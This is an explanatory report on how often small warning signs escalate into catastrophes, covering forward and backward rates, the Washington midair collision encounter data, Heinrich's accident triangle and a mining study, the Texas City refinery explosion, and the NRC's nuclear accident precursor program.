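# How Often Small Warning Signs Escalate into Catastrophes

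## What is a warning sign, and how do you measure how often one escalates?

A warning sign is an observed event or condition that could be an early stage of a disaster, such as two aircraft passing too close, a small cluster of an unfamiliar infection, an intruder on a company network, or shots across a disputed border. Investigators who work back from a disaster usually find some. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) lists the losses of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island and the Concorde crash among the accidents preceded by missed signals. But most warning signs don't lead to disaster, which makes it hard to triage them, or decide how much attention each should get and how soon. The same problem now arises in artificial intelligence, where a "warning shot" is a visible, limited AI failure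 that could alert people to a larger danger.

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, calls such events near accidents and notes an old assumption among engineers that only chance separates them from real accidents. Heinrich's triangle of minor and fatal workplace accidents made that assumption famous. A precursor is an event that completes part of a known sequence leading to a disaster, such as the failure of one safety system at a reactor whose core melts only if several fail. William Corcoran, writing in the same National Academy of Engineering volume, says a precursor has some, but not all, of the ingredients of something worse. According to the Academy's *A Note on Definitions*, some specialists count only the events immediately before an accident as precursors, while others include shifts in an organization's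 culture.

Escalation is growth from a warning sign to harm above a stated threshold within a stated time.

### Forward and backward rates

Suppose an industry records 1,000 warning signs a year and suffers one disaster a decade, and every disaster grew out of one recorded sign. Studying the disasters gives the backward rate, the share of disasters that a warning sign preceded, which is 100%. The forward rate is the share of warning signs that a disaster follows. Measuring it requires studying all 10,000 signs recorded in a decade, and because only one of them escalated, the rate is 1 in 10,000.

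Both numbers are correct, and simple arithmetic connects them:

forward rate = backward rate × (disasters per year ÷ signs per year)

With the figures above, that is 1 × (0.1 ÷ 1,000). If investigators accept weaker signs, so that the yearly count rises from 1,000 to 10,000, the forward rate falls tenfold while the backward rate stays at 100%. Accepting weak enough signs can raise any backward rate to 100%, so a high one is poor evidence that the signs were useful. An industry with 1,000 signs a year has nearly three a day, including on days when nothing goes wrong. A sign is useful only if disaster is more likely after it than without it.

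### Four choices behind every rate

A forward rate means little until you decide what counts as a sign, what counts as a disaster, the horizon (the period within which the disaster must happen to count), and who does the counting. A single accident can show how much these choices change the rate.

On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. The National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) attributes the collision partly to a failure to act on data about repeated close encounters. In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (2026), NTSB chair Homendy gave Congress several counts of those encounters. Defense News' *Safety board calls to end helo flights* (2025) gives the denominator, 944,179 commercial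 operations at the airport between October 2021 and December 2024. Over that period, a helicopter and an airliner came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically 15,214 times, or about once every 62 operations.

| Warning sign | Source of the count | Signs per year, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Within 1 nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | Automated position data | 4,680 |
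| Within 1,000 feet, helicopter on one of two river routes | Radar data | 790 |
| Cockpit order to avoid a collision, within 10 nautical miles of the airport | Ground receivers | 180 |
| Within 500 feet, helicopter on one of two river routes | Radar data | 67 |
| Within 1,500 feet sideways and 200 feet vertically | Proximity data | 26 |
| Close call in a pilot's report | Pilots | 18 |

The rows cover slightly different periods but the same collision. Its forward rate is 260 times lower when measured against the top row than against the bottom row.

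The escalation rate depends just as much on what counts as harm. If harm means a collision, one of the roughly 15,000 encounters escalated. If it means an order from the airliner's collision-avoidance system that the pilots must obey at once, helicopters triggered at least one a month, or at least one for every 390 encounters.

The choice of horizon can determine whether a rate is zero. The count of 15,214 stops at the end of December 2024, and the forward rate within that window is zero, but the collision came 29 days later. A loose horizon can make the rate too high. In the invented industry above, under a rule that counts any disaster in the year after a sign, related or not, all 1,000 signs of that year would count as having escalated. The forward rate would rise from 1 in 10,000 to 10% for the same events.

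The count also depends on who does the counting. An automated system at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) produced 874 preliminary risk reports for the area between June 2022 and May 2025. FAA reviewers, who looked mainly at whether anyone had broken a rule, classed none of them as a near midair collision, although pilots and controllers were reporting close calls throughout. Instruments also miss some encounters. The airliner's collision-avoidance system gives no orders below 900 feet during descent, and the two aircraft collided at about 278 feet. The third row of the table therefore omits encounters as low as the fatal one.

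### Three ways the count goes wrong

Some warning signs are recorded only because people searched for them after a disaster. After a crash, Tamuz writes, analysts at the national Aviation Safety Reporting System routinely search their database for near accidents under similar conditions. Much of the proximity data from Washington existed before the collision, but Homendy told Congress that the FAA was not using it to track risk. Hindsight makes such signs look more telling than they were, and searching only after disasters also biases the forward rate. Washington's encounters are in the table because a collision happened there. An airport with the same traffic pattern but no collision gets no such inquiry, so its harmless encounters are left out of the denominator. The FAA has since reviewed helicopter routes at other airports, and a forward rate needs that sort of comparison.

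Small signs also go unreported. According to the National Academy of Engineering, some organizations prefer to pass warnings on by word of mouth because a written report that a company knew of a problem can become evidence against it after an accident. The Aviation Safety Reporting System tries to counter this by offering pilots confidentiality and limited immunity, but Tamuz concludes that changes in the number of its reports are not a reliable guide to changes in safety. Similarly, drug regulators' guidance advises against using the rate of voluntary reports to estimate how often a side effect occurs, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

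American nuclear plants are the exception, because the law requires them to report and inspectors work on site. Even there, Sattison warns in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (2004) that changes in the criteria for selecting events make the long-run trend impossible to interpret. When the missing reports are mostly of harmless events, the forward rate looks higher than it is. Lowering the threshold for reporting would fix that, but it would make the serious reports harder to find among the false alarms.

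Other signs come to nothing because someone acted on them. For example, a conflict alert warns air traffic controllers when aircraft are on converging paths. Homendy cites a 2007 study of 607 such alerts, in which controllers near airports did not respond to 44%. When controllers did act, they had acted before the alert sounded 67% of the time. The alerts that led to nothing therefore include some for aircraft that were never in danger and some for aircraft that a controller had already separated, and counting the alerts doesn't distinguish between them.

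Any observed rate therefore depends on how people usually respond to the signs. If people defuse 99 of every 100 signs that would otherwise end in disaster, an observed forward rate of 1 in 10,000 would be 1 in 100 without their intervention. A manager who relaxes because the rate is low removes the response that kept it low. In 1974 a United Airlines crew misread an approach to Dulles Airport and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines. Six weeks later a TWA crew made a similar mistake and hit the same mountain.

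### When no disaster has happened yet

Often none of the recorded signs led to a disaster, so the observed forward rate is zero. The true rate is almost never zero, but the record still puts an upper limit on it. Suppose that each sign has the same unknown chance *p* of escalating, independently of the others. The chance that none of *n* signs escalates is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance shrinks as *p* grows, and the usual convention rules out any *p* that makes it less than 5%. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the 95% upper limit is about 3/*n*.

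So after 300 warning signs that did not escalate, the forward rate could still be 1%. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons who claimed zero deaths in their series of keyhole operations to use the rule, which they give for *n* above 30.

By the end of 2024, the Washington airport had 15,214 close encounters and no collision, so the rule puts the upper limit at about 1 collision per 5,000 encounters. At 390 encounters a month, that still allows nearly one collision a year. The large number of encounters doesn't lower the yearly limit, because multiplying the per-encounter limit by the number of encounters always gives three collisions over the period of observation. Lowering the yearly limit requires more years of observation without a collision.

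The limit also assumes that the signs are independent. If 300 signs came in 30 bursts of ten, and each burst had a common cause, the effective sample size is closer to 30 and the limit closer to 10%.

The upper limit is a poor best guess. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, propose 2/(5*n*) instead, which gives 0.13% for 300 quiet signs. In one of their examples, a hospital had two complications in about 500 feeding-tube insertions, a rate of 0.4%, then changed its procedure and had none in the next 125. Their formula gives 0.32% for the new procedure, and they read this as a sign that the change reduced the risk. That seems too generous, because even at an unchanged 0.4%, 125 insertions would pass without a complication about 60% of the time.

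Their complaint about the upper limit is sound, though, and *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* makes the same one. A bound chosen out of caution can backfire when a later calculation uses it as an estimate. The paper's remedy is Bayesian: the analyst states what was already known about similar cases, updates it using a record with no events, and carries the full range of remaining uncertainty into later calculations.

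The 3/*n* rule also assumes a single kind of disaster. Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, consider the case where several kinds have yet to appear. A simple limit that covers all *M* kinds at once is ln(*M*/0.05)/*n*. With 300 signs that did not escalate and 20 possible kinds of disaster, this raises the limit from 1% to 2%. They prove that no useful limit fixed in advance is valid when the list of kinds is open-ended, as it realistically is for a new technology, so the analyst has to use the pattern of what has already appeared.

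When there are too few recorded cases to count, people estimate risks with models, some of which produce very small probabilities. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) point out in *Probing the Improbable* that a calculated risk of one in a billion holds only if the argument behind it is sound. If the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the disaster has a one in a thousand chance of happening if it is, the total risk is just over one in a million. That is a thousand times the published figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. The same correction would barely change a forward rate of 10%.

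### Choosing the comparison

A forward rate is a kind of base rate, meaning how often an outcome occurs in a group of comparable cases. That group is called the reference class, and every event belongs to many reference classes. Hajek explains in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the probability of an event can change with the way one classifies it. For example, a pilot who has passed 1,400 feet from a helicopter near Washington has had one of 15,214 encounters, for which the upper limit on the forward rate was 0.02% at the end of 2024. The same event is also one of the 85 very close encounters, for which the limit was 3.5%.

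The narrower class resembles the case better but holds fewer examples, so it gives a looser limit on the rate. An analyst could narrow it further, to encounters at night (two-thirds of the reported incidents) or to helicopters above their permitted altitude (possibly more than half), until the class holds only the event itself. No formula determines where to stop, so a sensible analyst reports the rate for more than one class and explains which features seem to affect the risk of escalation.

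### Why a low rate can carry most of the harm

How urgent a warning sign is depends on the size of the possible harm as well as its chance. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposal for evaluating AI systems before deployment, treats expected loss as the product of the chance of a failure, the chance that the failure leads to harm, and the average severity of that harm. The second factor is a forward rate. Srivastava uses the product to keep track of these factors and doesn't claim that it forecasts losses. Multiplying chance by severity gives an expected toll of 0.01 deaths for a sign with a 1 in 100 chance of leading to one death, and one death for a sign with a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to 10,000 deaths.

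In many fields severity has a heavy tail, so a few events account for most of the total harm. Human height, by contrast, has a thin tail, and the tallest 1% of people contribute barely more than 1% of everyone's combined height. In a Pareto distribution, the standard heavy-tailed model, the chance that harm exceeds a size *x* is proportional to *x* to the power −α. If α is 1.2, an event ten times as large is only about 16 times as rare, and the worst 1% of events account for 46% of the harm.

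*The fair reward problem* (Sornette, Wheatley and Cauwels, 2019) explains where such tails come from, using wealth and scientific output as examples. Many small influences produce a bell curve when they add up, but a lopsided curve when they multiply. If skills multiply, for example, a person who is 50% better at each of ten sub-tasks is about 58 times as productive. Growth in proportion to present size can stretch the tail further. Findings about wealth don't automatically apply to disasters, and each field needs its own data, but an infection that passes from person to person, or malicious code that copies itself between computers, does grow by multiplication.

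Heavy tails also make quiet periods misleading. Suppose that of 10,000 signs, 999 cost $10,000 each, one costs $1 billion and the rest cost nothing. The billion-dollar sign accounts for 99% of the loss. The average is about $101,000 a sign, but without the disaster it is about $1,000. If each sign independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a billion-dollar loss, about 37% of batches of 10,000 will contain no disaster, and an estimate of the average cost based on one of those batches will be about 100 times too low.

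A forward rate becomes a forecast when someone applies it to the next sign. The forecast should then be calibrated, meaning that events given a 10% probability happen about one time in ten. A common measure of overall accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (0 or 1), where lower is better. Calibration is hard to check for rare disasters. By the 3/*n* rule, a forecaster who always says 1 in 10,000 would have to make about 30,000 forecasts, with no disaster among them, before anyone could conclude from the record that the number was too high.

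## Do minor workplace accidents predict fatal ones?

In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, a pioneer of accident prevention, used insurance records to estimate that out of every 330 workplace accidents, 300 hurt nobody, 29 cause minor injuries and 1 causes a major injury. In 1969 Frank Bird used about 1.7 million accident reports to estimate that for every major injury there are 10 minor injuries, 30 cases of property damage and 600 incidents with no harm. Safety managers still draw these ratios as a triangle, and many have taken it to mean that reducing small accidents will reduce deaths proportionally.

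### What the ratios count

The 1 at the top of Heinrich's triangle stands for a major injury, not specifically a death. According to Manuele's *Reviewing Heinrich* (2011), Heinrich counted as major any injury that a firm reported to its insurer or to the state compensation commissioner, which included almost anything beyond first aid. Manuele describes a safety director who had one death and 30 lost-time injuries in a year and thought this confirmed the triangle, although all 31 belong in its top tier.

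Nobody has found the original data, and Heinrich kept changing the description of the 330 accidents without reporting any new research. In the first edition of the book they "all have the same cause", in the second they are of the same kind, and in the third they also involve the same person. Taken literally, the third edition's description implies that a builder who falls ten floors has a 10 in 11 chance of not being injured. In the fourth edition Heinrich put the source at more than 5,000 cases. For the ratios to hold, over 4,500 of these would have to be files on accidents that injured no one, which firms rarely opened. Manuele doubts that the database ever existed.

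Paul Difford replied that missing data cannot show that Heinrich was wrong, and Rebbitt (2014), in *Pyramid Power*, accepts the point. But Difford also questions the popular use of the triangle. He doubts that a universal ratio would fit any particular company, and that cutting minor injuries cuts major ones in proportion. Rebbitt collects several later counts that support the doubt about a universal ratio, including figures by industry from the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator.

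| Count | Top tier (1) | Lesser injuries | Events without injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heinrich, 1931 | Injury reported to an insurer or the state | 29 | 300 |
| Bird, 1969 | Major injury | 10 | 630 |
| Fletcher, 1972 | Major injury | 19 | 175 |
| Tye, 1975 | Death | 53 | 480 |
| British oil production | Reportable injury | 4 | 126 |
| British hospital | Reportable injury | 10 | 195 |
| British construction | Reportable injury | 56 | 3,569 |

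The last column includes property damage where the researchers counted it. British construction recorded 28 times as many harmless events per reportable injury as oil production did. Accidents on oil installations may be more dangerous, or builders may record more trivial ones, and the ratio alone is not enough to tell which. Such ratios also change over time. In British labor surveys, lesser injuries outnumbered major ones by 12 to 1 in 1990 and by 20 to 1 in 1995–96.

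### Why 1 in 330 is not a chance of escalation

Even if Heinrich's ratio were stable, it would at best mean that a new accident drawn from the same mix has a 1 in 330 chance of being major. It would not give the chance that a harmless accident will be followed by a major one. None of his 300 harmless accidents turned into the major one, and the ratio covers no set time period, so a manager cannot use it to tell whether a near miss on Monday makes a serious injury more likely by Friday or by next year.

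Small harms outnumber large ones almost everywhere, whether or not they are connected, so the shape of the triangle is little evidence of a connection. A site might have 320 trips and cuts a year, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a major injury, and 10 falls from height, each with a 1 in 10 chance. It could expect about one major injury among its 330 accidents, matching Heinrich's ratio. Halving the trips and cuts would reduce total accidents by 48% but expected major injuries by less than 2%. Halving the falls instead would reduce total accidents by less than 2% but expected major injuries by 48%. The triangle is therefore useful for prevention only to the extent that small and large accidents come from the same hazards.

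### A test on 27,446 mines

Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, followed individual workplaces over time, which neither Heinrich nor Bird had done. American mines must report injuries and deaths to the federal government, along with certain dangerous events even if nobody is hurt, such as roof falls, explosions, entrapments and fires that burn for more than 30 minutes. Yorio and Moore linked these reports to each mine's working hours from 2000 to 2012. Their data cover 27,446 mines, nearly half of them sand and gravel operations. At least one miner died in each of 668 mine-years, where a mine-year is one mine observed for one year. Judging by how long the mines were active, the data cover about 215,000 mine-years, so roughly 3 in every 1,000 included a death.

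The researchers fitted a logistic model, which relates the odds of a yes-or-no outcome to a set of predictors. Here *p* is the chance that a mine has a death in a given year:

ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × (number of incidents at that mine in the previous year)

Each additional incident multiplies the odds of a death by e raised to the power *b*₁, the odds ratio. Deaths are so rare here that their odds and probability are nearly equal. Yorio and Moore ran the model separately for four types of incident, then ran a fifth version that included all four types and the hours worked at the mine.

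| One more of these in the previous year | Number recorded | Odds ratio, alone | Odds ratio, with controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 1,613 | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury with lost or restricted days | 99,643 | 1.10 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Other reportable injury | 47,643 | 1.19 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Reportable event without injury | 22,140 | 1.08 | 1.02 |

In the mines' records, lost-time injuries outnumber events without injury by more than four to one, because the law requires mines to report only a few kinds of harmless event. The recorded counts therefore don't form the accident triangle, in which less serious events are more common.

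The controls shrink every effect, mostly because they account for mine size. A large mine has more accidents of every kind, including fatal ones, so a high incident count partly reflects how many people work there. In the fifth model, doubling the hours worked multiplied the odds of a death by about 1.7, more than an extra disabling injury did. Moore, Yorio and colleagues (2020) treat the two columns as upper and lower bounds in *Heinrich Revisited*, a paper on the same mining data. Adjusting for hours could hide some of the real effect, since more hours worked also produce more minor incidents.

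One more near miss changes a mine's predicted risk only slightly. At the average risk of about 0.31% a year, it would raise the risk to about 0.34% if the odds ratio is 1.08, and would barely change it if the ratio is 1.02. Ten more near misses would multiply the odds by 2.2 at the higher ratio and 1.2 at the lower. About 25 near misses raise the odds as much as one disabling injury, since 1.08²⁵ is about 6.63, and the controlled figures give about 16. Both papers give about 83, which comes from dividing 6.63 by 0.08, but the model multiplies odds instead of adding them.

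Disabling injuries are the strongest predictor of deaths, but most deaths aren't preceded by one in the year before. Mines that had a death averaged 0.09 disabling injuries in the previous year, so at least nine in ten of those deaths followed a year without any. Events without injury were more common beforehand. Mines with a death had reported 1.21 of them per 200,000 hours worked in the previous year (about what 100 full-time employees work in a year), compared with 0.18 at other mines.

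Yorio and Moore also tried lags of less than a year, but no type of incident then predicted a death, so the study provides no evidence that incidents can be used to forecast deaths over weeks or months. They attribute this result to the number of zeros in the monthly data, which is plausible, since only about four of some 16,500 operating mines had a death in a given month. A short-term link therefore remains possible. The study does support the claim that mines with more incidents are more dangerous places to work over the following year. A mine with an unstable roof, for example, will probably have roof falls in both years, and a later fall may kill someone even if the earlier one did not cause it.

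For the same reason, the results can't show how many deaths a mine would avoid by cutting its minor incidents. Yorio and Moore expect "a decline of an unknown proportion", but their model doesn't show this, because it mixes differences between mines with changes at a single mine.

The researchers did find something closer to a triangle after they changed the measure of severity. After controlling for hours worked, mines that lost more than 100 working days to injuries in a year had 2.69 times the odds of a death in the next year compared with mines that lost none. Mines that lost 17 to 100 days had 1.75 times the odds, and those that lost 1 to 16 days did not differ significantly from mines that lost none. But the researchers chose these cut-offs after trying various groupings on the same data, and they write that the stronger evidence came "with some modest data manipulation". Testing the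 cut-offs on an independent set of mines would be fairer.

### Do fatal accidents have different causes?

Manuele's main objection is that minor and serious accidents often have different causes. Manuele has reviewed more than 1,700 incident reports and describes many serious injuries as singular events with several interacting causes and few similar incidents on record. This is one expert's judgment, and Manuele estimates that about 80% of the reports gave inadequate information on causes. The mine data are stronger evidence. Moore and colleagues list the leading causes at each level of severity, and the lists differ greatly. Roof falls make up 73% of the events without injury but 9% of deaths. Vehicles, conveyors and other powered haulage account for 29% of deaths and 0.4% of events without injury. Handling materials causes about a third of lost-time injuries but is not among the ten leading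 causes of death.

These lists may also explain why events without injury kept some predictive value after the controls while ordinary injuries lost theirs. Most of the events without injury were roof falls that could easily have killed someone, whereas a strained back from lifting is little help in predicting whether a truck will run over a miner.

Minor injuries have also often declined faster than serious ones. Manuele cites insurance data showing that between 1999 and 2003 the number of injury claims above $50,000 fell only about one-fifth as much as the number under $2,000. Bayona and colleagues (2024) show in *The Things That Hurt People Are Not the Same as the Things...* that the rate of nonfatal injuries in American construction fell sharply from 2010 to 2021 while the death rate stayed level. The same slow decline in serious injuries led seven multinational companies to pool 1,028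 incident cases, according to *Preventing Serious Injuries & Fatalities*, published by the American Society of Safety Professionals.

Those trends are inconsistent with a fixed ratio, but some of the gap may come from reporting. A firm can leave a sprained wrist off its records far more easily than a death. Rebbitt cites Mendeloff and Burns (2013), who found that American states with low rates of nonfatal construction injuries tended to have high death rates. Critics of the official figures attribute this pattern to poor reporting. If they are right, a low injury count can itself be a warning sign.

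Other studies have found that fatal and nonfatal accidents share causes. Bellamy (2015) examined 36 kinds of safety barrier failure in Dutch accidents and compared fatal with nonfatal accidents involving the same type of hazard. Every cause of the fatal accidents also appeared in the nonfatal ones, though in different proportions. In explosions, for example, ventilation had failed in 36% of the fatal accidents and 13% of the others. This is consistent with the mine data, because a roof fall that hurts nobody can help people understand fatal roof falls but reveals little about haulage accidents. Yorio, interviewed in the trade magazine ISHN (*The "safety triangle"*, 2018), named common causes as an important subject for future research, since the mine study had tested only whether the counts were related.

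### Texas City

A refinery can have few injuries and still be close to an explosion. On March 23, 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's Texas City refinery pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours without draining any. The level gauge showed the liquid falling, and a high-level alarm did not sound. The tower overflowed, relief valves opened, and liquid shot out of a stack and formed a cloud of vapor. An idling pickup truck probably ignited it. The explosion and fires killed 15 people and injured 180.

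The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) concludes that the refinery's very low personal injury rate misled BP about the danger. In July 2004 the site's managers reported a "best ever" injury rate to the head of BP's refining business. Six days before the explosion, the refinery's leader told supervisors that safety performance so far in 2005 might also be the best ever. Federal safety inspectors also focused on workplaces with high injury rates, which left less attention for rare catastrophes.

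Other records looked much worse. Leaks and spills from pipes and vessels rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. Accidents at the site had killed 23 workers over 30 years. The same stack had released flammable material in eight serious incidents in the years before the explosion, and neither BP nor the previous owner, Amoco, investigated them. Most startups of the unit had also produced high liquid levels in the tower. In late 2004, workers told consultants that managers worried too much about seat belts and not enough about the risk of a catastrophe.

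The injury rate had measured hazards such as slips and hand tools, which may have been under control, but an overfilled tower injures nobody until the vapor ignites. There had been eight earlier releases from the stack, so one release in nine led to an explosion. As a share of all leaks and spills, the rate was below one in 600, even using 2004 alone. The stack releases are the better reference class because they share a mechanism, but one in nine is probably too high as a general rate because investigators compiled the list only after a disaster, as they did at Washington's airport. According to Safety+Health's *Chemical Safety Board marks 20th anniversary of Texas City refinery explosion*, the industry has since developed indicators for this kind of hazard and begun tracking them.

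### Grading incidents by how bad they could have been

Manuele makes one exception to the case against learning from frequent accidents. He thinks they may predict severe ones where there is a source of high energy, such as moving machinery or live electrical equipment. Construction researchers have used this idea to grade incidents. In 2017, Hallowell and colleagues found that death or serious injury becomes the most likely outcome once a hazard releases about 1,500 joules, roughly the energy of an 80-kilogram person after a fall of 1.9 meters. The grader then checks whether a direct control was in place, meaning a safeguard, such as a guard barrier or fall-arrest harness, that targets the energy source and still works if someone makes a mistake. A warning to be careful doesn't count as a direct control.

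An incident that exposes a worker to more than 1,500 joules without a direct control counts as potentially serious, even if nobody gets hurt. Under this system, a crane load that drops beside a worker ranks above a stumble that breaks a wrist, though the injury rate would count only the broken wrist. Nuclear regulators grade events more formally, by estimating how likely each one was to end in a meltdown.

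Bayona and colleagues tested the method on 38 construction incidents, of which 13 were serious or fatal, 12 potentially serious and 13 minor. A panel of safety experts who did not know the outcomes judged whether each of seven suspected causes was present. Direct controls were missing in all of the serious cases and 8% of the minor ones. A work plan was missing or ignored in 92% of the serious cases and 23% of the minor ones. The other five factors, including unfamiliarity with the task and growing used to risk, did not differ significantly between these two groups. No factor separated the serious cases from the potentially serious ones, and the researchers conclude that companies can learn about deaths by studying high-energy near misses.

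That conclusion is plausible, but the study supports it less strongly than it appears to. By definition, every potentially serious case lacks a direct control, so the 100% figure for that group was certain in advance. The minor cases all involved less than 500 joules, so there was little energy to control. With only 12 potentially serious and 13 serious cases, the study could also have missed quite large differences between those groups. For example, a work plan was missing or ignored in 75% of the potentially serious cases and 92% of the serious ones, but the groups are too small to show whether that difference is real.

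In *Balanced approach to serious injury and fatality prevention*, Bayona, Hallowell and colleagues (2026) tested whether conditions on site, rather than past incidents, predict serious injuries and deaths. Trained observers at North American utilities and construction firms recorded what share of high-energy hazards had a direct control. The share averaged 54% and ranged from 17% to 92% between firms. The researchers compared these shares with injury records from 31 firms, covering 361 million hours of work. Each additional percentage point of hazards under control was associated with about 3% fewer serious injuries and deaths over the following four months. At that rate, a firm with 10 more points would expect about a quarter fewer.

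The study also found that the share of controlled hazards was about 4 percentage points lower for each additional recordable injury per 200,000 hours in the previous 18 months. A firm's ordinary injury rate therefore gives some information about its exposure to deadly injuries, as it did in the mines, though a single site can depart badly from this pattern, as Texas City did.

Four months is a much shorter horizon than the mine records could support, but the evidence for it is limited. The firms had 106 serious injuries and deaths during the 22-month study, an average of only about 19 in the four months that the model predicts. Some of the study's other results are odd. Firms with better safety briefings before each job later had more serious injuries, which the researchers suggest may reflect more honest reporting. Firms that controlled more of their hazards also had more injuries that led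 to a job transfer or restricted work.

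## How close do nuclear plant incidents come to a meltdown?

For each serious incident at an American power reactor, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) estimates the chance that it would have ended in core damage, meaning that the fuel overheats and may melt. An expert review of reactor risk recommended this kind of analysis in September 1978. Six months later, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and the NRC set up the Accident Sequence Precursor program in response. The program estimates a separate chance of escalation for each warning sign, unlike Heinrich's triangle, which offered one ratio for all accidents.

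### How the NRC scores an incident

The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains what happens to the reports of failures and shutdowns that plants must file. Engineers at Idaho National Laboratory check each report against a list of criteria. A report moves forward if it describes, for example, an emergency shutdown with complications, a loss of power from the grid, a leak of reactor coolant or the failure of a safety system. Reviewers can also move a report forward on their own judgment. This step screens out about 85% of reports.

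An NRC analyst examines the rest and quickly rules out some, for instance because the equipment was degraded but would still have worked. For the others, the analyst uses a computer model of that plant, which maps the combinations of failures that lead to core damage and gives each failure a probability. The analyst marks the equipment that failed in the incident as failed, keeps the usual failure probabilities for everything else, allows for repairs the crew could have made, and calculates the chance of core damage. Other staff check the result, and the plant's operator gets 30 days to comment on any incident that qualifies as a precursor.

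If the reactor shut down unexpectedly or lost power, the score is the chance of core damage given what had already gone wrong. The calculation still uses the normal chance of failure for equipment that worked, such as a second backup generator that started when the first did not.

If an inspection or test found broken equipment but nothing else happened, the score is the extra chance of core damage while the equipment was out of action, counting at most one year. For example, a plant might have a 1 in 100,000 chance of core damage in a normal year and a 5 in 100,000 chance in a year without one of its generators. If the generator was out of action for three months, the score is a quarter of the difference, or 1 in 100,000.

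An incident usually counts as a precursor if its score is at least one in a million. The threshold for shutdowns is higher at some plants, because the NRC excludes shutdowns that are less dangerous than a permanent loss of the plant's normal cooling. In March 2024, a transformer fire at the Waterford plant in Louisiana caused a shutdown that scored 6 in a million, which did not count because Waterford's threshold is 18 in a million. A loss of grid power at the South Texas Project that July scored 4 in a million and did count. The NRC calls a precursor "significant" if its score is at least 1 in 1,000.

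### From 165 reports to ten precursors

The NRC publishes its results every year, and released its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* (2026) in June 2026. According to the *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), plants filed 165 reports in 2024. The first screening removed 141, and analysts cleared 16 of the remaining 24. The last eight produced nine precursors, because a faulty generator at the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania counted once for each of the plant's two reactors. Inspectors found a tenth, a generator failure at Waterford, for which the plant had filed no report.

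Six of the ten involved emergency diesel generators, which run the cooling pumps when the grid fails. Nine scored between one and ten in a million, and the NRC had not yet settled the score of the tenth.

Most reports that look worrying at first turn out not to be precursors. An NRC review of the program says that in 2016 analysts ruled out 52 of the 63 reports that had passed the first screening. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* counts 63,005 events and conditions that the program evaluated for 1969 to 2005, of which 262 (0.42%) had an estimated risk of core damage above one in a million. That percentage is rough at best, because counts of precursors differ between sources. The same tally has 26 events above 1 in 1,000, while the NRC's current list has 49 at or above that level since 1973.

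The NRC found 74 precursors in the ten years from 2015 to 2024. Two of them, both losses of grid power, carried about 65% of the total risk. On average, each of these two carried about 67 times as much risk as each of the other 72. The chance of disaster is therefore heavy-tailed across precursors, even before considering how large the disaster might be.

The number of precursors has fallen. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2018 Annual Report* (2019) counted 138 for 2009 to 2018, nearly twice the latest ten-year total. But plants also filed 300 to 400 reports a year around 2018, about twice as many as in 2024, and the NRC tightened its screening criteria that year. Seven precursors of 1 in 10,000 or more occurred between 2010 and 2012, and the NRC did not record another until 2020.

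The NRC found no significant trend in the overall rate of precursors from 2015 to 2024, and it interprets this as a sign that its oversight works. It also found no trend in an index of the total risk from precursors. The second result is weak evidence because two incidents account for most of the index over those ten years, and one more bad storm could have reversed its direction.

### Adding up the probabilities

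If the scores are right, their sum is the expected number of meltdowns. Ten incidents that each had a 1 in 10 chance of a meltdown should produce about one. The NRC lists every significant precursor, and the 49 from June 1973 to February 2002 add up as follows.

| Significant precursors | Number | Sum of probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Browns Ferry, March 1975 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Rancho Seco, March 1978 | 1 | 0.30 |
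| All others before the Three Mile Island accident | 26 | 0.21 |
| All after the accident | 21 | 0.11 |
| Total | 49 | 1.02 |

One American power reactor suffered core damage in those years, at Three Mile Island. The NRC leaves that accident off its list of precursors because it led to actual core damage. Based on the scores, the expected number of meltdowns was 1.02, and one occurred.

The match is weak evidence that the scores are accurate, because it rests on a single accident. One observed event is compatible, at the 95% level, with an expected number from about 0.03 to 5.6, so the scores could be several times too high or too low and still fit the record. Even if every score were exactly right, there was a 30% chance that none of the 49 incidents would end in a meltdown.

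The total also depends heavily on how two incidents are scored, which is a matter of judgment. At Browns Ferry in Alabama, an engineer using a candle to look for air leaks set fire to electrical cables. The fire disabled all the emergency core cooling systems of one reactor, and the crew cooled it with pumps meant for other jobs. At Rancho Seco in California, an instrument failure cut off the main supply of water to the steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor. Faulty readings then hid the problem until the steam generators had boiled dry. If the right score for Browns Ferry were 0.1 instead of 0.4, the total would fall to 0.72.

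Less serious precursors hardly matter for the sum, since a thousand incidents at 1 in 100,000 would add only 0.01.

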